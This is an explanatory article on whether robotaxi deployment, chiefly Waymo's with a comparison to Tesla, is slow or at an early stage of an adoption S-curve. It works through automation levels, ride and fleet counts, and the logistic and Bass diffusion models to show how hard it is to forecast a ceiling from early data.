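# Is self-driving car deployment slow, or early on an adoption S-curve?

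## What does it mean to call self-driving car deployment slow, or early?

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to do some or all of a human driver's work. Most people who ride in one as passengers do so in a robotaxi, a taxi with nobody at the wheel. The largest American operator is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. By the autumn of 2026, Waymo was carrying the public in more than a dozen US cities, but people still did nearly all the driving in those cities.

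Some observers call deployment slow because many forecasters expected driverless cars to be everywhere by now. Others call it early, meaning that robotaxis are at the start of an adoption S-curve. Many successful technologies have followed this curve, with use growing slowly at first, then steeply, then leveling off near a ceiling. The two camps often argue as if only one of them could be right, but whether they actually disagree depends on what they mean by "slow" and "early" and on which cars they count.

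### Who is driving

"Self-driving" is an imprecise term. SAE International, an engineering association whose classification is commonly used by regulators and carmakers, advises against it in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Some people use the term for a car with no driver present, others for a car whose occupants leave the driving to software, and others for any car in which software does part of the driving.

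SAE's scheme has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5. At Level 2, which is supervised driver assistance, the software steers, brakes and accelerates while a person in the driving seat watches the road, reacts to whatever the software misses and stays responsible throughout. The software can work well enough that the person rarely has to do anything, but that person is still the driver, even if they stop paying attention.

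From Level 3 up, the software does all of the driving. A Level 3 system works only in certain conditions, and a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4, that person becomes a passenger. SAE gives the example of a faulty brake that pulls the car to the left in stop-and-go traffic. With a Level 2 system, the human driver notices and corrects the steering. A Level 4 system has to detect the fault itself, correct for it and bring the car to a safe stop.

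Level 4 systems, which include today's robotaxis, work only within set limits on place, weather, speed or time of day. A Level 5 system could drive anywhere, and in any conditions, that a person of ordinary skill reasonably could.

Automation levels don't measure deployment very well, because a level describes what the manufacturer designed the system to do. A Level 4 prototype with a test driver aboard is still Level 4, although it has saved nobody's labour. Level 4 is also not always hard to reach. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition for decades. A more useful test of deployment is whether a car is driverless, meaning that it operates with no human driver or safety monitor in the vehicle.

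A driverless car may still get remote assistance, in which a person gives it information or advice from a distance when it meets something it can't handle. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for a large object in its lane. A remote worker looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to go ahead. In another, the car cannot get past unannounced roadworks, and the worker sends it a new path. In both cases the software does the steering and braking. If the worker did these in real time, SAE would call it remote driving, which it does not count as automation. A company that relied on remote driving would still need drivers, while one that relies on remote assistance may still need many workers, though each can in principle look after several cars.

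### Where the cars may go

A self-driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is built for. An early California permit shows how narrow that domain can be. In June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services in the state, let General Motors' subsidiary Cruise charge the public for driverless rides. The permit covered 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets, at no more than 30 miles an hour, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and never in heavy rain, fog or smoke.

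The geographical part of these limits is the service area, the mapped and approved zone where a robotaxi may operate. The software may be able to drive outside this zone. SAE notes that a manufacturer may also set limits for business reasons, such as expected revenue or risk management. A small service area is therefore hard to interpret from outside, because it could result from weak technology, caution or low demand.

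Service areas have mostly been growing. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion over a single week in late October that extended the service down the coast from Los Angeles to Torrance and north in San Diego to La Jolla. But operating conditions can become more restrictive even when the service area stays the same. The following month, Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, though riders could still reach the same places on slower roads. California's regulators had stepped in after repeated incidents in construction zones, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

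### From 2009 to 2026

Google started its self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, in January 2009. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, a blind man, rode through Austin in a small prototype with a top speed of 25 miles an hour. Waymo (2020) describes this as the world's first ride in a self-driving car on public roads. Two years after that ride, the company began carrying a selected group of early riders around Phoenix.

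Waymo opened driverless rides in Phoenix to the public on 8 October 2020, eleven years and nine months after its self-driving project began. Until then, only 5–10% of its rides that year had been driverless, all of them for early riders who had signed confidentiality agreements. Other members of the public had ridden with an employee monitoring the car. At the launch, Waymo still planned to bring back some rides with a trained operator later that year to cover a larger area.

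Before August 2023, Cruise could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco only at night and in limited areas, while Waymo could offer free driverless rides but needed a safety driver in the car to charge. On 10 August, the state commission allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour (CPUC, 2023). Commissioner John Reynolds said at the time that the commission did not yet have the data to judge the cars against human drivers. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road.

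Waymo carried on, and its expansion sped up in 2026. In February it opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on the same day, and Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) put its new total at ten metropolitan areas. On 1 September it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) put the total at 14 cities.

The first city took almost twelve years, and most of the others came within about a year. Before most of those launches, InsideEVs' *Waymo Self-Driving Taxis Will Hit 12 U.S. Cities By 2026* had already described a rollout that went slowly at first and was now "happening all at once". That description is consistent with both the view that deployment is slow and the view that it is early.

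### What the two words claim

Calling deployment "slow" means little without saying what it is slow compared with. There are at least three possible comparisons. One is with what people promised, which anyone can check if, for example, a company said it would have a driverless fleet by a certain year. Another is with other technologies, such as how many years they took to get from first sale to a given share of users. A third is with the pace that would be useful, given how many people die on the roads or cannot drive themselves.

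The same deployment can be slow by one of these benchmarks and not by another. Robotaxis might miss every date executives announced and still spread as quickly as most earlier inventions did, yet be painfully late for a blind person in a town without service. People who disagree about whether deployment is slow have sometimes just picked different benchmarks, and more data on robotaxis won't resolve those disagreements.

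Calling self-driving car deployment "early on an S-curve" is a forecast that steep growth will follow and that use will end up far above its present level, so what has happened so far cannot alone make it true. The small number of robotaxis today is not evidence for the forecast, because technologies that became widespread and technologies that never caught on both started small, and they may look much alike for a while. The forecast also needs at least a rough date, because without one, someone could keep calling deployment "early" after any number of years without growth.

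Deployment can be both slow and early, because "slow" compares the present with a benchmark, while "early" is a claim about the future. Suppose a company promised in 2016 that driverless cars would provide most taxi rides by 2021, and they reach that share in 2040, after a steep climb in the 2030s. Someone in 2026 could correctly call deployment slow, because the promise was already five years overdue, and also early, because the steep climb was still to come.

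Deployment can also be slow without being early, as it would be if robotaxis stalled at a few dozen cities.

Robotaxis could follow an S-curve and still have a low ceiling if, for instance, they were profitable only in dense, warm cities where many people already take taxis. The period of rapid growth would then be short, and part of it might already be over. Anyone who argues that deployment is early on an S-curve therefore has to argue that the ceiling is high, as well as that adoption will follow the curve.

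### What to count

Both claims are about how much driverless driving there is, and people measure this in several ways:

- Weekly paid rides, the number of fare-paying trips that a service completes in a week. This is Waymo's usual public figure. A ride of six blocks counts as much as a ride to the airport.
- Vehicles. A fleet count shows how much a company has invested, though some of the cars may be parked. It can also be hard to get: Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, complained that Waymo keeps its exact fleet sizes to itself.
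- Miles. These are the natural unit for crash rates, but they include empty miles, which a robotaxi drives with no passenger aboard. In California nearly half of Waymo's miles are now empty, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.
- Service area in square miles, which shows where a person could get a ride and leaves out how many cars are there to provide one. The area that Waymo added in October was about as big as the whole Houston zone of its competitor Tesla, as Lambert noted, and that comparison leaves open which company carries more people.
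- Cities, the figure that makes headlines.
- The share of all trips, or of all miles, that driverless cars provide. Anyone who asks when they will replace human drivers needs this one.

The number of cities may be the hardest of these measures to pin down, though it looks the simplest. A careful person could date the arrival of robotaxis in San Diego to any of three stages in 2026. In early July, Waymo was about to start driverless rides there for its own employees, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). On 1 September, it began gradually admitting members of the public from a list of tens of thousands who had signed up. On 14 October, it opened the service to anyone in the city who downloaded the app, according to that day's edition of Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

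The unit is uncertain too. On the day Waymo announced its fourteenth city, Herger counted 13 metropolitan areas. That is three more than the ten metropolitan areas in February, but comparing Waymo's two announcements gives a gain of four. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) also conceded to critics that the service does not cover all of any city where it operates, let alone the suburbs.

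Deployment looks most different when measured by number of rides than by share of all trips. Hubbard reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there, or about 357,000 a week. California has about 39 million people. If each of them makes just two trips a day, by any means of transport, they make about 546 million trips a week, and Waymo provides roughly 0.07% of them, or one in 1,500.

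Waymo's Californian service grew from nothing, so at some point it provided a tenth of its present number of rides, or about 36,000 a week. On the same assumption, its share of Californians' trips was then about 0.007%. Rides have since risen tenfold, which is strong growth for any company, but the share of trips that Californians made in some other way fell only from 99.993% to 99.93%, a change too small for a traffic survey to detect.

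The assumption of two trips a day is crude and includes journeys on foot and by bus, so Waymo's share of car trips alone must be somewhat higher. A better estimate would not change the overall pattern much. Another tenfold rise would bring the share of all trips to about 0.7%, and a third and fourth would bring it to 7% and then to 65%. Each step is the same proportional increase, but almost all of the change in traffic would come in the last one.

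## How does an adoption S-curve work, and what can its first years tell a forecaster?

Waymo's rides in California can't keep rising tenfold indefinitely. Four more tenfold increases would bring them to more than six times the number of trips Californians now make by all means of transport combined. On an adoption S-curve, use grows by the largest amount about halfway to its ceiling, and growth slows after that.

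### Where the S comes from

The classic study of adoption S-curves is *Hybrid Corn* (1957), in which the economist Zvi Griliches fitted curves to records of hybrid corn planting from 31 states. In the 1930s, farmers in the American Midwest began to replace their old seed with hybrids, which breeders made by crossing inbred lines of corn. Iowa's farmers planted hybrids on 6% of their corn land in 1935 and 90% in 1940.

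He summarized each state's history by the share of corn land that hybrids would eventually cover (the ceiling), the date when they reached a tenth of that ceiling, and the speed of the climb. Iowa reached a tenth of its ceiling in about 1936, took about four years to climb from 12% to 88% of it, and ended with hybrids on all its corn land. Alabama reached a tenth of its ceiling in about 1948, climbed at half Iowa's speed, and was heading for a ceiling of 80%.

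Griliches argued that the curve took this shape because seed companies could keep multiplying their output while most fields still grew the old corn, but corn land was limited and each year's growth left less room for the next. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, also noted that farmers doubted the new seed was any good and almost never planted all their land with it the first time. They adopted it faster where they stood to gain more. Hybrids yielded 15–20% more than the old seed nearly everywhere, so the gain in bushels per acre was much larger on rich Iowa land than on poor land in the South.

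Sociologists put more weight on personal differences between adopters. In his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*, Everett Rogers sorted adopters into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. *A Discrete Choice Framework for Modeling and Forecasting The Adoption and Diffusion* (El Zarwi, Vij and Walker, 2017) presents this scheme alongside the economists' models. Griliches had already argued that these differences help explain which farmers adopt first, but mostly cancel out across whole states, where profit determines how fast adoption spreads.

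In 1961 another economist, Edwin Mansfield, studied how twelve innovations spread through firms in four industries. A simple model of firms imitating one another matched the records quite well. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), Frank Bass modeled sales of household goods to both imitators and people who buy without waiting for anyone else. He tested the model on past sales of eleven products, and it gave good predictions of when sales had peaked and how high.

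Falling prices can produce the same curve without imitation. Suppose people differ in what they would pay for something, with a few at each extreme and most in the middle, and its price falls steadily. A few enthusiasts buy first, then the large middle group in quick succession, and finally a few holdouts. El Zarwi and colleagues trace this "threshold" model to a 1969 study of grain-harvesting machines. Because imitation and falling prices can both produce an S-curve, the curve's shape is weak evidence about what is driving adoption. For robotaxis, early ride counts may instead mainly reflect how fast a company can put cars on the road.

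### The two formulas

The logistic curve, which Griliches used, is

N(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

where N(t) is use at time t, K is the ceiling, t0 is the date when use reaches half the ceiling, and r is the growth rate at the very start, when the ceiling is still far away. With a little calculus, the formula gives the growth rate at any later point:

percentage growth = r(1 − N/K)

On a logistic curve, use that has reached 1% of its ceiling still grows at 99% of its original percentage rate. At 10% of the ceiling it grows at 90% of that rate, and at the halfway point it grows at half. So for a long time the curve is almost the same as an exponential curve, whose doubling time never changes.

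The formula has no starting date, because N is above zero however far back one goes. Griliches therefore had to choose one, and he used the date when N reached a tenth of its ceiling. Nobody can date the start of robotaxis that way yet, because their ceiling is unknown.

The Bass model is

dN/dt = (p + qN/K)(K − N)

Here N is the number of people who have adopted so far and K is the number who ever will, so K − N is the number still to adopt. The first bracket is the chance per unit of time that any one of these remaining people adopts. The coefficient of innovation, p, has a constant effect and represents people who adopt on their own. The coefficient of imitation, q, has more effect as N rises, because there are more adopters to imitate. If p is zero, the model becomes the logistic curve that Mansfield used.

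El Zarwi and colleagues illustrate the model with p at 0.005 and q at 0.3, which they chose only to show the curve's shape. If time is measured in years, those who have not yet adopted do so at a rate of 0.5% a year at launch, 3.5% once a tenth of eventual adopters have joined, and 15.5% once half have. About 6% of eventual adopters have joined after five years, 25% after ten and 88% after twenty.

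The Bass model counts first-time buyers. Weekly paid rides include repeat trips, so they can grow because new people start riding or because existing riders ride more often. An S-curve can still fit total rides, but p and q no longer describe only first-time adoption.

### What a slowdown can mean

Waymo reported about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026. Rides grew fivefold in the first eleven months and doubled in the next eleven, so the doubling time rose from under five months to eleven.

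Waymo's growth fell from about 16% a month to 6.5%, too large a drop this early for a logistic curve with a high ceiling. If robotaxis were heading for even a tenth of all trips in California, Waymo's current share of about 0.07% would be 0.7% of that ceiling, and nearing the ceiling would have reduced the growth rate by less than one-hundredth. The ceiling may be far lower than a tenth of trips. Something outside the formula, such as a shortage of cars or a regulator's order, may have held growth back. Or rides may never have followed a logistic curve.

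Suppose that the low ceiling is the right explanation. The logistic curve has three unknowns, so three points are enough to determine it. When the points are equally spaced in time, the ceiling comes from

1/K = (u1u3 − u2²) / (u1 + u3 − 2u2)

where u1, u2 and u3 are 1 divided by each ride count in turn. With rides in thousands, these are 0.020, 0.004 and 0.002, which makes 1/K equal to 0.000024 / 0.014. The ceiling is then about 583,000 rides a week. That would be a very low place to stop: it equals about a tenth of a percent of the trips that Californians alone make.

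The table shows what happens to this forecast when the middle figure changes and the other two stay where they are.

| Rides a week in April 2025 | Ceiling | Share of ceiling reached by March 2026 | Halfway date | Forecast for February 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250,000 (reported) | 583,000 | 86% | about June 2025 | 571,000 |
| 200,000 | 800,000 | 63% | about December 2025 | 714,000 |
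| 160,000 | 10.1 million | 5% | mid-2028 | 1.46 million |

All three curves start at 50,000 and pass through 500,000 in March 2026. Nearly all the growth on the first curve has happened by then, while nearly all the growth on the third is still to come. If the middle figure were about 158,000, growth would have been exactly exponential and the formula would give no ceiling.

The forecast is most sensitive to error at the bottom of the table. If the middle figure were 165,000 instead of 160,000, a change of 3%, the ceiling would fall from 10 million to 3 million. Ride counts are rarely accurate to within 3%, since companies tend to announce round numbers on dates they choose. So a forecaster can learn almost nothing about a logistic curve's ceiling from its early, nearly exponential part.

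The reported figures look more robust than that, but only if we assume that the ceiling caused the slowdown. Under that assumption, if the true middle figure were 10% higher or lower than 250,000, the ceiling would still lie between about 550,000 and 650,000. But the formula has no term for production or permit delays, so a fit treats any loss of speed as the approach of saturation. If Waymo was short of cars in 2025, the 583,000 reflects that shortage and would be out of date as soon as the cars arrived.

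The curve has three unknowns, so it can match three points exactly whether or not the process is logistic, as long as the numbers are still rising and their growth is slowing. The perfect fit is therefore not evidence for the curve either, and testing the curve would take a fourth point.

### How early fits have fared

Forecasters with more than three data points still have much the same trouble. In work reported in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994), Modis and Alain Debecker made some 35,000 fits to simulated data. They took logistic curves with known ceilings, added errors to the points, and fitted each curve again from part of its length. Their rule of thumb was that if the data cover at least half the curve, and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be off by less than 20%, with 90% confidence. Those conditions are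 favorable, since the data really did come from a logistic curve. To use the rule, a forecaster also has to know whether the data have reached the halfway point, which is usually the matter in dispute.

The errors can also fall mostly in one direction. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) wrote that fitting programs generally set the ceiling too low, and that noisy data make this worse. His remedy was to run several fits with different weights and keep the one with the highest ceiling, within reason. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

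Marketing researchers found a similar problem with the Bass model. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, examined why the estimated ceiling is so often close to the number of adopters in the last period of the data, wherever the data end. They also examined how the imitation coefficient tends to shrink as later years are added. Waymo's estimated ceiling of 583,000 fits the first pattern, since it is only 17% above the last figure used to calculate it. Scaling every estimate upward would be rash, though, because a follow-up study, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (2002), found that estimates can also drift the other way, depending on whether the true curve is lopsided and in which direction.

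*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives the most general account of what goes wrong in early forecasts ("sigmoid" is another word for S-curve). It splits growth into a push, which makes use multiply, and a damping term, which is close to 1 at first and falls to zero at the ceiling. Early data reveal a lot about the push but very little about the damping. In the logistic formula, the damping term is 1 − N/K, where N is current use and K is the ceiling. This term starts to fall very slightly from the first day, so in principle perfect measurements would reveal the ceiling even in the early years.

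But real damping doesn't have to work that way. Sandberg and colleagues construct curves that grow purely exponentially until they reach half their ceiling, then begin to slow. Two such curves, one with a ceiling ten times higher than the other, are identical until the lower one reaches its halfway point, so no amount of earlier data could distinguish them, even with perfect measurements. A robotaxi service could easily behave this way. It might grow as fast as its factory allowed until it had served everyone who wanted a ride at the going price, and its ride counts would show no sign of the slowdown beforehand.

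In the same paper, the researchers simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as each new batch of cases came in. Until the real turning point arrived, the fits kept placing it close to the date of the forecast. Forecasts of "peak oil" have a comparable record. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have kept predicting an imminent peak since then, while production rose. In July 2020, a paper that used a sophisticated S-curve method forecast a worldwide total of 14.12 million Covid-19 infections. The count was at least ten times that by the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote.

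Choosing the formula that best fits the data does not solve the problem. Sandberg and colleagues quote a 1998 study in which Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam generated data from known growth models and found that goodness of fit was a poor guide to which model had produced the data.

The early years give a forecaster the growth rate, and with it a fair idea of the next year or so if nothing intervenes. Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, calls it naive to extend such growth forever, even when the data look exactly exponential, and hopeless to estimate the ceiling from too short a stretch of the curve. Modis, who is more confident about S-curves in general, regards logistic growth as a natural law and argues that a forecast should hold as long as events stay within the range that the data already cover. For robotaxis, that range includes regulators taking cars off the road, so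 by his rule a forecast should hold even if there is another suspension.

A forecaster can also assume a ceiling instead of estimating it from the data. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (Jung, Schröder and Timme, 2023) set it at the total number of cars on the road, on the assumption that electric cars could replace them all. At the start of 2022, only 1.4% of the world's cars were electric, and in most regions exponential and logistic curves fitted the data with similar growth rates, as expected so far below the ceiling. Even with the ceiling fixed, the projected date when half of Germany's cars would be electric ranged from about 2027 to about 2032, depending on whether the model was exponential, logistic or Bass.

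The ceiling for robotaxis is less obvious than the ceiling for electric cars. An electric car does the job of the car it replaces, while robotaxis might take over all car trips or only those that people now make by taxi. A forecaster can't tell which from ride counts alone, because the answer depends on prices, regulation and what people want from a car.

Knowledge of that kind can be more useful than a fitted curve. Griliches quotes a 1925 article by Henry A. Wallace, who founded a hybrid seed company the following year. Wallace wrote that nobody had inbred seed for sale yet, but he was certain that the revolution would come "within 10 or 15 years." Iowa switched to hybrid corn between 1935 and 1940. Wallace knew a lot about corn breeding, but he had no adoption data to fit because adoption hadn't started.

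### One total, many cities

Waymo's weekly total is a sum over cities that opened at different times, so it may not follow the single curve with a single ceiling described so far. Griliches pointed out that a sum of logistic curves is usually not itself logistic, although it can come close if the parts develop in similar ways.

Suppose a company runs robotaxis in two cities, and ridership in each is heading toward 100,000 rides a week. A forecaster fits a logistic curve to the total and correctly finds a ceiling of 200,000 for those two cities. The company then opens in twelve more cities of the same kind, and the total eventually reaches 1.4 million. As a forecast for the country, the curve was too low by a factor of seven, because the data behind it contained no information about cities where the company had not yet opened.

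Steady expansion can mislead a forecaster too. If a company opens two cities a year, and each grows along its own S-curve to 50,000 rides a week, the national weekly total will eventually rise in a straight line, by about 100,000 a year. It might go from 200,000 to 300,000 and then to 400,000. Growth has then dropped from 50% to 33%, and a logistic curve through those three points has a ceiling of 600,000. A year later the total is 500,000, and a curve through the latest three points has a ceiling of 800,000. The forecaster will keep predicting that the total is about to level off, and will be wrong until the company runs out of new cities to open.

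If the number of openings doubled every year instead, the national total could grow exponentially even while the oldest cities stood still.

Hybrid corn also spread region by region, because breeders could not sell Iowa's seed in Georgia. They had to develop new hybrids for each region's climate and pests, so Griliches described hybrid corn as a method of inventing rather than a single invention. He separated the date when good seed became available in a place from the speed at which farmers then accepted it. Southern farmers had hardly any good hybrids to buy until the mid-1940s, so their late adoption did not show that they were slow to accept them. A resident of a city without robotaxis is in the same position, and we can't tell from the small national share of robotaxi trips whether that person would use one.

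Seed companies first sold hybrid corn where they expected the most profit. As it spread beyond the Corn Belt, adoption generally became slower and its ceiling lower. If robotaxi companies have also started with their best markets, multiplying the results from Phoenix or San Francisco by the number of American cities will give too high a total.

Ceilings can rise, however. Griliches thought that better hybrids or a better market for corn would raise them. In 1957 he estimated the ceiling at 53% of corn land in Louisiana and 60% in Mississippi. In 1960 he expected adoption in the South to level off at 70–80%.

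## How fast have robotaxi services grown?

Waymo's count of weekly paid rides is the longest record of robotaxi growth in the United States. It rose from about 10,000 in 2023 to more than 500,000 in late 2026. Waymo reports the count at irregular intervals, usually as "more than" a given number.

The figures up to April 2025 come from Waymo and its parent, Alphabet. Tiger Global, a Waymo investor, gave the December 2025 figure in a letter to its clients. The February figure comes from Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026), a post about a $16 billion funding round. Levin reported the March milestone in *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, and Stumpf (2026) gave the October figure in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The November figure comes from Sataua's article on Waymo's crash rates.

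| Date | Weekly paid rides | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | about 10,000 | Waymo announcement |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | Waymo announcement |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | Waymo announcement |
| February 2025 | 200,000 | Waymo announcement |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | Alphabet, to investors |
| December 2025 | 450,000 | Tiger Global letter |
| February 2026 | more than 400,000 | Waymo |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | Levin |
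| October 2026 | more than 500,000 | Stumpf |
| November 2026 | more than 500,000 | Sataua |

The 2023 figure is the least comparable with the rest because Waymo could not charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August of that year. The February 2026 figure ("more than 400,000") is lower than the December 2025 figure (450,000), but rides may not have fallen, because the February figure is only a minimum.

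Waymo's monthly and yearly totals fit its weekly figures. According to Waymo's *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025), the service passed a million rides a month in the spring of 2025, or about 230,000 a week. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, an average of 288,000 a week, which is about what one would expect in a year that began below 200,000 a week and ended near 450,000. By the end of the year, Waymo had given just over 20 million rides in total, about three-quarters of them in 2025.

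Waymo's rides had already risen fivefold in the year or so before May 2024, so the doubling time stayed at about five months from 2023 until April 2025. It then lengthened to eleven months. Waymo has announced no new milestone since March 2026. If rides had stayed at 500,000 from then until November 2026, growth would have stopped.

They probably did not stay there. California requires robotaxi companies to report their trips, and as Hubbard found, Waymo's rides in the state reached about 357,000 a week in September. Two rough methods can turn that into a national figure:

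- By miles. Waymo drove about 28 million miles in California from April to June 2026, out of 50.7 million driverless miles nationwide, or 56%.
- By cars. At the start of September, Waymo kept at least 2,100 of its 3,800 or so cars in California, or about 55%.

If California's share of rides was the same as its share of miles or cars, Waymo gave about 640,000 rides a week nationwide in September. This may be too high, since cars in cities where Waymo opened recently could well be less busy than cars in San Francisco. But even at 640,000, rides grew only 28% in the six months since March, and at that pace they would take about 17 months to double. So the doubling time has lengthened again, from 11 months to 17 or more.

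Waymo's mileage is still growing quickly. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) puts the company's driverless total at 271.3 million miles from 2020 to the end of June 2026. Waymo drove almost a fifth of those miles from April to June 2026.

Revenue would be a useful check on the ride counts, but Alphabet does not publish Waymo's separately. It includes Waymo in a division called Other Bets, along with an internet service and other ventures. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reported that the division's revenue was $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, 8% more than a year earlier, while its operating loss grew from $1.43 billion to $2.05 billion. The revenue increase looks weak next to the growth in rides, but Waymo's revenue could still have grown fast if revenue fell elsewhere in the division.

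### Cars, and rides per car

Waymo's fleet has grown more slowly than its rides did in 2025. In December 2025 the company recalled 3,067 vehicles to fix how its software behaved around school buses, which gives a good idea of the fleet's size at the time. It had about 3,900 cars by the middle of 2026 and about 4,000 in October, a rise of 30% in ten months. At that rate, the fleet would take more than two years to double.

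If Waymo gave 500,000 rides a week with 3,067 cars, each car averaged about 23 rides a day. This is probably slightly too high, because the ride figure is from March and the fleet had presumably grown since the December count. Using the 450,000 weekly rides reported in December gives about 21 rides a day.

Waymo's figure of 500,000 weekly rides is a minimum, so with 4,000 cars, each car gave at least about 18 rides a day in the autumn. If the total was still 500,000, Waymo had added almost a thousand cars without getting more rides. If it was near 640,000, each car gave about 23 rides a day, the same as before. Waymo's announcements are too vague to show whether demand is running short, as the first case would suggest, or cars are, as the second would.

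Most of Waymo's cars are still in the three areas where it had commercial service at the start of 2025, although it was in 15 cities by October 2026. A city-by-city count that Herger republished from Bloomberg on 1 September shows more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, which together make up about two-thirds of the fleet. Dallas had 100, Orlando and Houston had a little over 50 each, and San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa had a few dozen each.

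Although Waymo expanded from three cities to 15 in less than two years, most of its riders are probably still in the first three. A city with 50 cars can provide perhaps 8,000 rides a week if its cars are as busy as average. Opening such a city adds less than 2% to the national total, and its effect on growth depends on how many cars Waymo adds there later.

### Were there four million trips a month?

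On the day of that count, Herger published an estimate that Waymo might be giving around 4 million rides a month. That is about 920,000 a week, nearly double what Waymo was reporting. He scaled up from a figure of 1.4 million rides a month in the Bay Area, which had just under a third of Waymo's cars.

The method is reasonable, but his starting figure is almost certainly for the wrong area. According to Hubbard, Waymo gave about 315,000 rides a week in all of California in June, which comes to about 1.35 million a month. If the Bay Area alone had 1.4 million rides a month, the 900 or more cars in Los Angeles would have given none. Each Bay Area car would also have needed to give 39 rides a day, far above the fleet average.

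If the 1.4 million is instead the total for California, where Waymo keeps about 55% of its cars, the same calculation gives about 2.5 million rides a month nationwide, or around 590,000 a week. That is consistent with Waymo's "more than 500,000". Waymo would also have had good reason to announce 920,000 rides a week, because that would have been close to its year-end target.

### Waymo's targets

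That target is a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Waymo wrote in December 2025 that it was "on a path" to reach it, and one of its co-CEOs repeated the goal to Bloomberg in March, when Waymo was providing half that many rides. It had nine months to double its rides, and the previous doubling had taken eleven, so the goal was ambitious but not unreasonable.

DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported that Waymo would use part of a new $5 billion loan to expand its fleet from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) added an intermediate goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Both targets come from unnamed people familiar with the plans, and Waymo had not confirmed them when the news broke.

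Waymo's target of a million rides a week depends on adding the extra cars in its fleet target. With 8,000 cars, Waymo would need about 18 rides per car per day, a rate it already achieves. With 4,000, it would need about 36, far more than it has ever achieved.

Getting those cars on the road in time looks very hard. Between December 2025 and October 2026, Waymo's fleet grew by about three cars a day. To go from 4,000 cars on 19 October to 8,000 on 31 December, it would have to grow by about 55 a day. Waymo would then need to add another 12,000 in 2027, or about 33 a day.

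Waymo has manufacturers lined up. Stumpf reported that Hyundai planned to build "tens of thousands" of its Ioniq 5 electric cars for Waymo, and that a van made by the Chinese company Zeekr was already entering service in three cities. The older cars in the fleet are Jaguar I-Paces. The past year's rate of three cars a day may be a poor guide to 2027, though a better one to the last ten weeks of 2026, because a factory can raise its output abruptly when a new production line opens.

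By 5 December, Waymo had not announced reaching a million weekly rides or 8,000 cars, and had given no ride figure more precise than "more than 500,000". Weekly rides were an estimated 640,000 in September, so they would have to rise by more than half in about three months to meet the million-ride target. If they kept growing at the pace of the previous six months, Waymo would end the year at a little over 700,000 a week.

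If Waymo had 20,000 cars at the end of 2027 and each gave 18 to 23 rides a day, it would provide 2.5 to 3.2 million rides a week. Rides would again be doubling roughly as fast as they did in 2024, and one company's purchasing decisions would have changed the shape of the national curve.

### Tesla

Tesla is the only other company that now has a noticeable share of driverless miles in the United States. It opened its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with ten or twelve cars, and employees rode along as safety monitors. It began running some cars there without monitors in January 2026. It expanded driverless rides to Dallas and Houston in April; to Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July; and to Fort Worth and San Antonio in November.

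That makes eight metropolitan areas with driverless service. Tesla also operates in the San Francisco Bay Area, but every car there has a safety driver, so those rides should count as supervised driver assistance. Tesla's public totals have often combined supervised and driverless service, which makes it easy to overestimate how much driverless driving the company does.

Unlike Waymo, which reports rides, Tesla reports miles. Its driverless total rose from 380,000 miles in late July 2026 to more than a million by 3 September, an average of roughly 100,000 miles a week (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Lambert reported that by mid-October Tesla had driven 558,000 driverless miles in a single week. Weekly miles therefore grew more than fivefold in about two months, doubling about once a month.

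Few companies keep up such growth for long, and this growth started from almost nothing. Waymo was averaging 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the spring, seven times as many as Tesla drove in its best week. Waymo drove more miles in each of its three largest markets than Tesla did in all of its markets combined.

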